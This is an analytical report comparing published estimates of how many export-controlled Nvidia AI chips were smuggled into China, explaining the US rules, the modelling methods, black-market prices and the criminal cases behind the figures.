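# How many advanced AI chips have been smuggled into China: the competing estimates and their methods

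## What counts as a smuggled chip, and how the figures are expressed

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to have a licence to sell buyers in China the most capable AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run AI models. Smugglers have taken many chips there without a licence, and nobody has counted them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power, through the end of 2025. Jensen Huang, co-founder of Nvidia, which designs the chips, insisted for years that there was no evidence of any smuggling, as Grunewald recounts in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026).

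In all these estimates, a smuggled chip is one physically moved into mainland China in breach of US export controls. Whether a shipment was a breach depends on the chip model and the date, because the US government has changed the rules repeatedly.

### The rules in date order

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department put export controls on advanced chips with certain characteristics. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and enforces them. Nvidia's A100 was already on the market by then, and Chinese companies could have stockpiled it lawfully, so an A100 in a Chinese server room is weak evidence of smuggling. An H100 is better evidence because Nvidia launched it in March 2023, when the controls were already in force.

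BIS tightened the rules a year after first issuing them. The package that took effect on 17 November 2023 kept the China-wide licence requirement and closed loopholes in it, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

Nvidia also designed a weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H20, to stay within the limits. China legally imported almost $18 billion worth between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when Commerce began to require a licence for it as well. Three months later the Trump administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Shipping an H20 to China was therefore legal in March 2025, illegal in May without a licence, and legal again on paper by late summer. Beijing then restricted H20 imports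 itself, and Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling picked up again when legal sales failed to resume.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the US would also permit sales to China of a much stronger chip, the H200, which belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation along with the H100 and H20. BIS began to review applications case by case in January 2026. According to the think tank Institute for Progress (2026), the policy covers chips up to the performance of the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which leaves Nvidia's newer and stronger Blackwell generation (the B200 and B300) off limits. Under the terms in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers receive, and an outside laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

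Even the licensed trade in H200s has no firm public count. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and announced in November that it had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The same article relays a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Grunewald thinks only about 40,000 had entered the mainland. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue, since $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of their price.

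The licensed H200 sales do not affect either headline estimate, since Grunewald and Fist's covers only 2024 and Epoch AI's stops at the end of 2025. Until then, any H100, H200 or B200 on the mainland had very probably arrived illegally. From 2026 onwards, an H200 may have been imported under licence, so anyone who extends the estimates will have to subtract the licensed chips.

The most recent change came on 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent to these countries will go on to China. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The document also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing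 scheme from January 2025 that BIS had never enforced and that does not affect any of the counts.

### The route, and what falls outside it

Smuggled chips usually reach China through a company in a third country that buys them lawfully and then re-exports them. Diversion means sending a chip that was sold legally abroad on to China, and resale means selling it to a user there. CNAS distinguishes small buyers, who buy modest quantities from resellers, from cloud companies that order in bulk from server makers and send on part of what they receive. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, also found Chinese universities among the channels.

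In August 2024 the news site The Information reported that a broker had handled a $120 million purchase of servers containing 2,400 H100s for an electrical-appliance company in China. That is $50,000 a chip, including the servers. The order was big enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff.

Chinese companies also use restricted chips through remote access, which means renting computing power from a data centre abroad and sending work there over the internet. These chips never enter China, so they do not count as smuggled. Grunewald gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm that installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. US officials suspect, and Megaspeed denies, that some of its chips went on to China, where they would count as smuggled.

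Remote access was generally legal for years, provided that neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. BIS spelled out the ownership condition in guidance on 31 May 2026, under which exporters need a licence to supply a Chinese-owned company even when it is outside China, according to a summary by Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight. An unlicensed sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, breaks US rules but does not add to the count of smuggled chips.

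The November 2026 rule goes further and requires a licence for the renting itself once it is large enough. The threshold is 12 million on the scale that BIS uses for processing performance, which Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates to about 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts recommender systems like those that online shops and social networks run. It is now also disputed whether the older arrangements were always lawful. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions on that point "significant but contestable".

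Some published figures combine smuggled chips with remotely accessed ones. Grunewald estimates that together they probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips alone make up roughly a third. The two shares are compatible because Epoch AI's estimate excludes remote access.

### Units, periods and kinds of claim

In a count of chips, an old A100 counts the same as a new B200. Researchers who want to measure computing power convert the chips to H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one H100. Epoch AI measures computing power by the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second.

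The conversion rates can be worked out from Epoch AI's table of cases. In one case, Epoch AI counts 400 A100s as 126 H100e, so an A100 is worth about 0.3 H100e. Another entry has roughly 24,000 chips, 55 percent of them B200s, with a combined power of about 44,000 H100e. If the other 10,800 chips are Hoppers worth one H100e each, the 13,200 B200s supply the remaining 33,200, or about 2.5 each. One B200 therefore counts for about as much as eight A100s.

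Newspapers and prosecutors tend to work in dollars. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion in AI chips between April and July 2025. To convert such a sum into a number of chips, one has to know whose price it is, because buyers in China may pay one and a half to two times what the server maker charged. The research firm SemiAnalysis uses electrical power. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. That total excludes the chips Nvidia designed to fit the US rules, as *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) notes. To convert gigawatts into chips, one has to assume how much power each chip draws and decide whether to include the servers and cooling around it.

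| Figure | Unit | Period | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 140,000 (Grunewald and Fist) | Chips | 2024 | Modelled total |
| 660,000 (Epoch AI) | H100e | Through 2025 | Modelled total |
| Nearly 300,000 (Epoch AI) | H100e | Through 2025 | Sum of publicly alleged cases |
| Over $1 billion (Financial Times) | Dollars | April to July 2025 | Reported smuggling |
| More than 1.5 gigawatts (Nanos and colleagues) | Electrical power | Published late 2026 | Total from a supply-chain model |

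Much of the apparent disagreement disappears when the estimates are compared in the same units and over the same period. The figures in the first two rows differ by a factor of almost five. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI also published a median count of 169,000 chips, about a quarter more than the CNAS model's 136,000 (the unrounded form of its 140,000). The 2024 gap is wider in H100e, 159,000 against 103,000, because Epoch AI assumed that more of the smuggled chips were Hoppers and fewer were A100s. Most of the 660,000 comes from 2025, which Grunewald and Fist did not try to cover. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells.

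The second and third rows use the same unit and cover the same period, but they differ by a factor of more than two because Epoch AI was counting different things. The smaller figure is a tally of chips that prosecutors or journalists have publicly alleged to be diverted or missing. It could be too high, since courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It could also be too low, since it leaves out any scheme that nobody has noticed. Epoch AI tried to correct for both problems in the larger figure, so the fact that known cases add up to far less than 660,000 does not show that the estimate is wrong.

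### Why nobody has a count

BIS, the natural body to count smuggled chips, is badly placed to do so. In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist wrote that it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. It reportedly had only two in-house Mandarin speakers as of May 2024. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit what its officers can investigate inside China.

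The companies that make and sell the chips have more money and better records, but they often don't know the final destination either, because a chip may change hands several times after the first sale. The law also gives them little reason to track the chips. An exporter faces criminal penalties only for a wilful violation, and although BIS can impose civil penalties on a company that did not know of a breach, it is reportedly reluctant to do so. Grunewald and Fist conclude that firms have an incentive to check only enough to avoid legal trouble.

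Outside researchers were able to trace smuggled Western chips in Russian weapons because Ukrainian soldiers recovered the hardware. Nobody can recover chips from Chinese data centres in the same way, and people who gather such information in China risk retribution from the state. Chinese court records do not help either, because selling these chips is not illegal in China.

In trade statistics, China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports shipping to China, according to Nanos and colleagues. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first sent them, so China counts a server that travels from Taiwan through Malaysia as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan doesn't count it as an export to China. The gap is decent evidence of a large indirect trade, but it can't be converted into a number of chips because the same customs category includes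 ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

### How the models produce a range

Because no count exists, both CNAS and Epoch AI rely on Monte Carlo simulation. For example, an analyst might want to multiply the number of smugglers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, but know neither number. The analyst writes down a plausible range for each, with some values more likely than others. A computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the two and records the result, then repeats this thousands of times. The median is the middle result. Dropping the lowest 5% and highest 5% of results leaves the 90% interval, and the analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value lies within it.

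For Epoch AI's total, that interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. The upper end is much farther from the median of 660,000 than the lower end is, though the ratios are similar, at 2.4 above and 2.3 below. Multiplying uncertain numbers tends to produce this skew, because the few draws in which every input is high give very large totals. The skew also means that the medians for individual years do not sum to the median for the whole period. Epoch AI's medians for 2024 and 2025 sum to 639,000 H100e, while its median for the two years together is 663,000 before rounding.

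The interval reflects the analysts' own uncertainty and depends entirely on the ranges they chose at the start. More draws smooth the curve, but they can't correct a range that excludes the true number of smugglers.

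## Estimates from sellers and sales inside China

Chinese law does not forbid selling smuggled chips, so sellers advertise online, talk to reporters and sign contracts. Grunewald and Fist based their estimate for 2024 largely on the evidence these sellers leave. The two had first tried to make an estimate in 2023, when there was hardly any trade to observe.

### The forecast of October 2023

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by the same two authors, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would reach China that year. The evidence at the time consisted of reports of small underground markets in Shenzhen and a video on Chinese social media of somebody with four H100s.

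They thought smugglers could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they set out to. They worked through how a buyer might obtain chips unnoticed in other countries and move them to China, assuming BIS would enforce the rules on roughly its existing budget. Their simulated totals ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. For 2024, they gave an even chance of more than 12,500 if smugglers made a concerted effort.

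Their median for the same year, published in June 2025, was about eleven times as high. Most of the new evidence came from journalists. Early reports had described sales of tens of chips at a time, but in 2024 several newspapers found brokers selling hundreds or thousands.

CNAS also proposed testing directly for large-scale smuggling by keeping a register of exported chips and inspecting a random sample. Suppose 10,000 chips out of 1 million are missing. Each randomly chosen chip then has a 1 percent chance of being missing, and the chance that n inspections find no missing chips is 0.99 to the power n. That falls to 10 percent at n = 229, so 229 inspections that found no missing chips would give 90 percent confidence that fewer than 10,000 were missing. BIS had no such register, and in 2025 CNAS was still recommending that it create a database of chip locations and owners.

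### Vendors multiplied by volume

Grunewald and Fist's 2025 model covers small purchases from resellers, made through shell companies, and bulk orders by cloud companies. To estimate the reseller purchases, they multiply the number of vendors in China by the average vendor's sales.

To estimate the number of vendors, they started with a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that about 70 sellers were openly advertising controlled Nvidia chips. Their own searches turned up a similar number. They thought the true number could be half or double that, since some sellers may have no chips or may run several storefronts, while others never advertise. They set a 90% interval of 38 to 150.

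Volume per vendor is much harder to estimate. The news reports they collected suggested an average of about 200 chips a year, or 17 a month, but also mentioned single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800. They used that average as the bottom of their range and 1,000 a month as the top. They set the range this high because some large professional smugglers may have escaped notice, though they acknowledge that reporters are more likely to hear about big orders than small ones.

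For ranges this wide, a sensible central value is the geometric midpoint, the square root of the two ends multiplied together, which is proportionally the same distance from both ends. The midpoints are 75.5 vendors and 130.4 chips a month per vendor, or 1,565 a year. Multiplying the number of vendors by the yearly figure gives about 118,000 chips, not far from the published median of 136,000.

| Vendors | Chips per vendor per year | Total for the year |
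|---|---|---|
| 70 | 200 | 14,000 |
| 38 | 1,565 | 59,000 |
| 75.5 | 1,565 | 118,000 |
| 150 | 1,565 | 235,000 |
| 70 | 12,000 | 840,000 |

The total varies by a factor of four across the range of vendor counts and by a factor of about sixty across the range of volumes per vendor. If both inputs follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, volume per vendor accounts for more than 85 percent of the variance in the result. Sales records from a few representative vendors would therefore narrow the estimate far more than finding additional sellers would. The spread is also wide because each run of the simulation uses a single average volume for all vendors, as Epoch AI points out. A high draw therefore applies to the whole market, and vendors with high and low volumes never offset each other.

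In the cloud route, smugglers use a real cloud company in South or Southeast Asia as a front. Grunewald and Fist counted roughly ten suitable providers in each of four countries (Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam) and assumed that at most a quarter took part, giving one to ten fronts. They assumed each front orders between 10,000 and 100,000 chips a year, because a bigger order would attract press coverage, and diverts 40 to 99 percent of them. Multiplying the midpoints gives about 63,000 diverted chips a year, while the extremes give 4,000 and 990,000. These inputs are less certain than the vendor figures because they mostly come from reasoning about what a cautious smuggler would do.

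The authors then assigned a 75 percent chance that smugglers used only the reseller route on a large scale in 2024, and a 20 percent chance that they used both routes. The last 5 percent covers the possibility that the whole framework is wrong, and in those runs the simulation draws from a broad spread of other outcomes. The cloud route therefore has little effect on the median, though it adds to the upper tail. The 20 percent may look low given what US officials now suspect about Megaspeed.

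Grunewald and Fist describe their model's output as anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, and Epoch AI gives the 90% interval as 17,000 to 772,000. In one passage, Grunewald and Fist write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000, but their model supports somewhat less confidence. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale with the model's median and interval has only about 60% of its probability above 100,000, which fits the "more likely than not" they use elsewhere.

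They also compared the result with Huawei's AI chips and the roughly 1 million H20s that Nvidia reportedly shipped in 2024. Smuggled chips would make up between 1 and 40 percent of the computing power for training AI models that China acquired that year, with a median estimate of 10 percent.

The authors expect that they have underestimated how hard smuggling is, because they modelled how a large operation could succeed and paid less attention to how it could fail. In the cloud route, for example, they subtract nothing for shipments that customs officers seize. This would make the estimate too high. Vendors who sell privately and in bulk could make it too low, and there is no good way to tell which error is larger.

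### The online listings

Grunewald and Fist also searched for H100s and H200s on the Chinese shopping platforms Taobao and JD.com and on Baidu Tieba, a forum where people trade informally. They found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. Some Tieba sellers said how much stock they had, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. If every listing had the average stock for its type, the total would be 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or 98,400 chips, as of December 2024.

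That result is close to the model's estimate and to a Chinese start-up founder's guess that China had more than 100,000 H100s in 2024. But the agreement is weak support. The calculation applies an average from a few Tieba sellers to listings on all three sites, and different sellers may be advertising the same goods. It also measures stock at one moment, while the model estimates a year's sales. The two are not independent either, because the same searches helped to set the number of vendors in the model.

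The authors call the data patchy and probably unreliable. They think some listings were fake or for counterfeit goods, and that the biggest deals never appeared online. They use the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists, which seems like the right use for them.

The Wall Street Journal's reporters verified only 25 of the roughly 70 sellers they found. With 25 vendors and the midpoint volume, the reseller method gives an estimate of 39,000 chips. 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing about the trade in B300 servers, also illustrates the concern that some apparent sellers have no chips. It follows a broker who flew to Shenzhen in August 2026. He found forty or fifty people outside a hotel where the owners of some servers were supposedly staying, all of them middlemen like himself. Two months later he had not closed a deal. Servers were much scarcer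 by then than in 2024, so brokers with nothing to sell were probably more common too.

The same article contains evidence that a few participants handle far more chips than the average. An employee of a chip services company told 财经杂志 that the more official channels sell B300 servers in lots of at least 128, or 1,024 chips at eight per server. That is slightly more than the top of the CNAS range for a month. The co-owner of a data centre in Guizhou, built from 2025 onwards, described equipping it with about 512 H200, 64 B300 and 128 H100 servers. That would be some 5,600 chips at one private site, more than in any single deal that Grunewald and Fist cite. Most sellers in such a market may sell nothing while a handful sell thousands, so an average taken from news reports could be far too high or far too low.

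### A billion dollars in three months

In *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025), the Financial Times concluded that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after the US restricted the H20 in April 2025. Its reporters reviewed dozens of sales contracts and company filings and spoke to several people with direct knowledge of the deals.

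The most popular product was the B200, which US rules had always barred from China. The April restriction took away the legal alternative, and some buyers turned to the black market. Distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui also sold H100s and H200s.

One Anhui company, whose name translates as Gate of the Era, accounted for close to $400 million in sales together with its affiliates, though it had existed only since February. People familiar with its business said it received at least two shipments of a few hundred servers each, with eight B200s in a server. That is consistent with the sales figure, since $400 million buys a little over 800 servers, or about 6,500 chips, at the July price of up to $489,000 a server. A vendor selling that many chips in two or three months is well above the CNAS ceiling of 1,000 a month.

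Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or roughly $42,000 each, assuming that 55 percent were B200s. The newspaper's prices put a B200 at between $52,000 and $61,000 including its share of the server, so the remaining Hopper chips would have to have sold for around $23,000 each. If nearly all the chips were B200s, the count drops to between 16,000 and 19,000. The total computing power hardly changes, at about 44,000 H100e, because B200s are more powerful, so in this case the H100e estimate depends less on the assumed mix of chips than the chip count does.

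The $1 billion is a partial count, since it covers only the deals that the reporters could document or that their sources knew about. They did not verify one distributor's claim to have sold ten racks of the GB200, a larger Blackwell system, for about $5.6 million each. The figure may also count some servers twice, because Gate of the Era sold partly through secondary distributors, and a server sold twice inside China can appear in two contracts. Many of the servers originally came from Supermicro, so the same chips may also appear in the US case against that company's employees.

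These three months were unusual, so multiplying by four, which gives $4 billion or almost 100,000 chips, is not a reliable way to estimate the year's total. Buyers had just lost access to the H20, and some were rushing to order before expected new US controls on Southeast Asia. B200s had only become available in quantity in mid-May. Several distributors told Wu and Olcott that sales dropped noticeably after the US relaxed the H20 restriction in July.

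### Black-market prices

If smuggled chips were scarce relative to demand, buyers in China would have to pay much more than buyers in the United States. In 2024 they mostly paid not much more than US prices and received the chips within weeks, according to news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected. By July 2025 the premium on a B200 server was about 50 percent, though the price had fallen since May as supplies arrived.

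The price of a B300 server in China rose sharply in 2026. The Next Web (2026) put it at around 4 million yuan in late 2025, close to the US price of $550,000. Pan, Mo and Chen of Reuters reported on 30 April that it was about 7 million yuan ($1 million), nearly twice as much as a few months earlier. By 10 October sellers in Shenzhen were asking more than 17 million yuan, or about four and a half times the US price, according to 财经杂志. In December *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that put the price at $3 million.

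| Date | Server | Price in China | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | B200 | Over 4 million yuan | Wu and Olcott |
| July 2025 | B200 | 3 to 3.5 million yuan | Wu and Olcott |
| Late 2025 | B300 | About 4 million yuan | The Next Web |
| April 2026 | B300 | About 7 million yuan | Pan and colleagues |
| September 2026 | B300 | Over 15 million yuan | 财经杂志 |
| 10 October 2026 | B300 | Over 17 million yuan | 财经杂志 |
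| Early December 2026 | B300 | $3 million | 方 |

Reuters' sources attributed the higher prices to a smuggling crackdown that had dried up supply and to strong demand from Chinese technology companies. Prices alone don't show how much each contributed. Older hardware also became more expensive. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. The shortage seems to be specific to China, because 方 also noted that the cost of renting a B300 rose there by nearly 10 percent from mid-November while it was falling in the United States. That rise came after the new US rule on remote access, which pushed Chinese companies to look for chips in China.

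The highest figures are asking prices for immediate delivery, and few servers may sell at those prices. On 8 September a contract for delivery within four to eight weeks priced a B300 server at 10.3 million yuan, about a third below the spot price that month. But buyers could not rely on such contracts. One broker told 财经杂志 that a seller who had promised a server for 7 million yuan could break the agreement, pay a 30 percent penalty, resell the server for 13 million and still earn 3 to 4 million more than by honouring the agreement.

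The low prices of 2024 fit a supply that was large relative to demand, which gives some support to the CNAS estimate over the vendor calculation's low end of 14,000 chips. Prices alone can't show how large the supply was, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese buyers would have bought at that price. Prices have risen since then, so the same sum now buys fewer chips. In mid-2025, $1 billion bought roughly 16,000 to 24,000 chips. At the Shenzhen asking price of October 2026, it would buy about 400 servers, or 3,200 chips.

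## Estimates from chips diverted outside China

Smugglers buy chips outside China and then divert them into the country. These transactions leave invoices, shipping papers and messages, which US prosecutors have used to bring a series of criminal cases. Epoch AI based one half of its estimate on these cases and others that journalists uncovered.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the three had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as though for its own use. Many of the servers allegedly went from the United States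 to Taiwan and then to this company, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China.

The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors quantify only part of what reached China, at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that most of the company's servers went there, because it had no capacity to house so many. Grunewald uses press reports to identify the company as OBON, a Bangkok firm. He points out that $2.5 billion worth of servers would need over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

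The defendants allegedly fooled inspectors with thousands of dummy servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection, a surveillance camera filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which reviews the indictment, adds that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data centre space. An inspection that only counts the servers in a warehouse is therefore weak evidence that none were diverted.

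Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its employees deceived it. Sun's plea is strong evidence of a scheme, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips (141,000 H100e), half of them B200s. At the same price per chip, $510 million would buy only about 16,000 chips.

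### The other prosecutions

The other American cases are much smaller.

| Case | Period | Amount | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 2024–2025 | $2.5 billion sold to the intermediary, at least $510 million sent to China | One guilty plea, one denial, one fugitive as of March 2026 |
| EarthMade, California | 2023–2024 | More than $300 million | Owner charged |
| Hao Global, Texas | October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempts | Company and owner pleaded guilty, two other men charged |
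| Janford Realtor, Florida | Arrests in November 2025 | 400 A100s exported, 50 H200s stopped | Four men charged |

The Hao Global case is the best established legally, because the company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, both pleaded guilty in October 2025. But the $160 million reported in the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* covers H100s and H200s that they exported or tried to export, to China and elsewhere. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that probably reached China, based on the plea deal. $160 million would buy more than 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. Prosecutors separately accuse a New York businessman, Fanyue Gong, of having workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of a fake brand, "SANDKYAN".

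Gerut (2025), in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*, reported that the men allegedly behind a company called Janford Realtor sent chips from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, gives the chip counts and reports that the ring received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China.

Epoch AI also lists about 1,600 H100s under the name ALX Solutions. This entry appears to refer to a case mentioned in the BBC's *Trio charged over alleged plot to smuggle Nvidia chips from US*, in which two Chinese nationals were charged with routing goods through shipping firms in Malaysia and Singapore between 2022 and 2025. Another entry, for about 10,000 H100s, concerns Aperia, a Singaporean cloud company whose chief executive has pleaded not guilty in Singapore.

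The EarthMade case became public too late to be included in Epoch AI's list. Federal agents arrested the company's owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer Servers* (2026). Kovar (2026) reported in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million in one deal. At that price, about $281,000 a server, $300 million would buy a little over 1,000 servers, or some 8,500 chips at eight per server. The alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, roughly two years before the public heard of them, and schemes from 2025 may take as long to become public.

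### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's list has twelve entries, which add up to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100e. Supermicro and Megaspeed, the Singaporean firm that rented servers to Alibaba, make up almost 90 percent of the H100e. The Megaspeed entry consists of about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not locate in an audit.

Epoch AI then discounts the list for false allegations and chips that never reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers arrived. The evidence for Megaspeed is weaker, so it counts anywhere from none to all of the missing chips. It also applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, assuming a median accuracy of 80 percent. Working back from the published results gives about 130,000 H100e after these adjustments, a little under half of the list.

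The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggled chips that has been detected. If 130,000 H100e from known cases reached China and those cases are a quarter of the total, the total is 520,000 H100e. A detection rate of 10 percent gives 1.3 million, and one of 80 percent gives about 160,000. Setting the rate too low distorts the total more than setting it too high by the same amount. Cutting the rate from 25 to 15 percent adds about 350,000 H100e, while raising it to 35 percent removes about 150,000.

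Epoch AI's main text gives the detection rate a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent with a median of 25 percent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent with a median of 24.5 percent. The footnote is probably closer to what the simulation used, because 24.5 is the geometric mean of 10 and 60, while the geometric mean of 10 and 80 is 28.3. The choice mostly affects the low end of the estimate. At a detection rate of 60 percent, the 130,000 known H100e imply a total of about 217,000.

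There is little direct evidence for any of these rates. Epoch AI borrowed from research on other crimes, in which investigators detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because investigators who find a repeat offender's records also learn of earlier shipments that they can no longer stop. That seems right, but the analogy is still loose. If the borrowed rates count offenders, they could understate the share of chips detected, since an operation that moves tens of thousands of chips leaves more traces than one that moves fifty. But an offender with a large, well-run front company may be better at hiding.

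A newly discovered case does not automatically raise the estimate either, because the estimate already includes undiscovered chips. At a detection rate of 25 percent, three quarters of the smuggled chips would still have been hidden in April 2026, or 390,000 H100e in the example above. EarthMade's 8,500 chips would be about 2 percent of this hidden total.

### Averaging the two halves

The calculation from known cases gives a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The other half of Epoch AI's estimate starts from resale inside China and extends the CNAS vendor calculation to 2025. It widens the range for the number of vendors that year to 20 to 200, and allows for far larger sellers during the months when the US restricted the H20. Unlike Grunewald and Fist's calculation, it lets each vendor's volume vary around a shared market level. It also assumes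 that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through the visible market, and scales up the result to account for buyers who import chips without a broker. This half has a median of 700,000 and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the halves by drawing a number from each and taking a weighted average, with more weight on the known cases. This produces its headline median of 660,000 and interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

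Averaging skewed numbers in this way pushes up the median. If a quantity is equally likely to be 200, 600 or 1,800, its median is 600. Averaging two independent draws gives nine equally likely results: 200, 400, 400, 600, 1,000, 1,000, 1,200, 1,200 and 1,800. The median is now 1,000, because one high draw raises the average more than one low draw reduces it. The interval also narrows, because an average of 1,800 requires two high draws, so its probability drops from one in three to one in nine.

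The narrowing is only justified if the errors in the two halves are independent. A rough reconstruction uses two bell curves on a logarithmic scale, with the published medians and intervals, and puts 60 percent of the weight on the known cases. Independent draws give a median of about 660,000 and an interval of roughly 290,000 to 1.5 million, almost exactly Epoch AI's result. If the two halves were perfectly correlated, the median would be about 600,000 and the interval would widen to 200,000 to 1.9 million.

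The two halves of Epoch AI's model are probably only partly independent. Five brokers and small sellers, with about 9,300 chips among them, appear in both halves, and press reports of their deals also informed the range for volume per vendor. The Financial Times' $1 billion of sales may include servers from the Supermicro indictment, and both figures influenced the model. But the two most uncertain inputs, the detection rate in one half and the volume per vendor in the other, are based on mostly separate evidence. I would therefore trust the median to within about 10 percent as a summary of Epoch AI's own inputs, and treat the interval as somewhat too narrow.

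Epoch AI averages the two halves of its estimate rather than adding them, so chips that appear in both do not inflate the total. Double counting could only happen within one half, for instance if Megaspeed and the intermediary in the Supermicro case were the same company. Epoch AI thinks they are different companies, since Megaspeed reportedly bought directly from Nvidia and from another server maker, Aivres.

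### ChinaTalk's estimate

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated that smugglers had brought 452,000 H100e into China. Epoch AI dates this estimate to April 2025, which must be a mistake. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Zakaria says he raised his median for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, because of news of the Supermicro indictment, so he finished the estimate in spring 2026.

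For 2024 he took the CNAS median of 140,000 chips and counted each as one H100e. Adding the 312,000 for 2025 gives 452,000. He also added the low ends and the high ends of the two years' ranges to get a 90% interval of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. That interval is too wide unless both years' estimates are sure to be wrong in the same direction.

Epoch AI compared its medians with those of CNAS for 2024 and ChinaTalk for 2025:

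| | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 | 1.24 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 | 1.30 |
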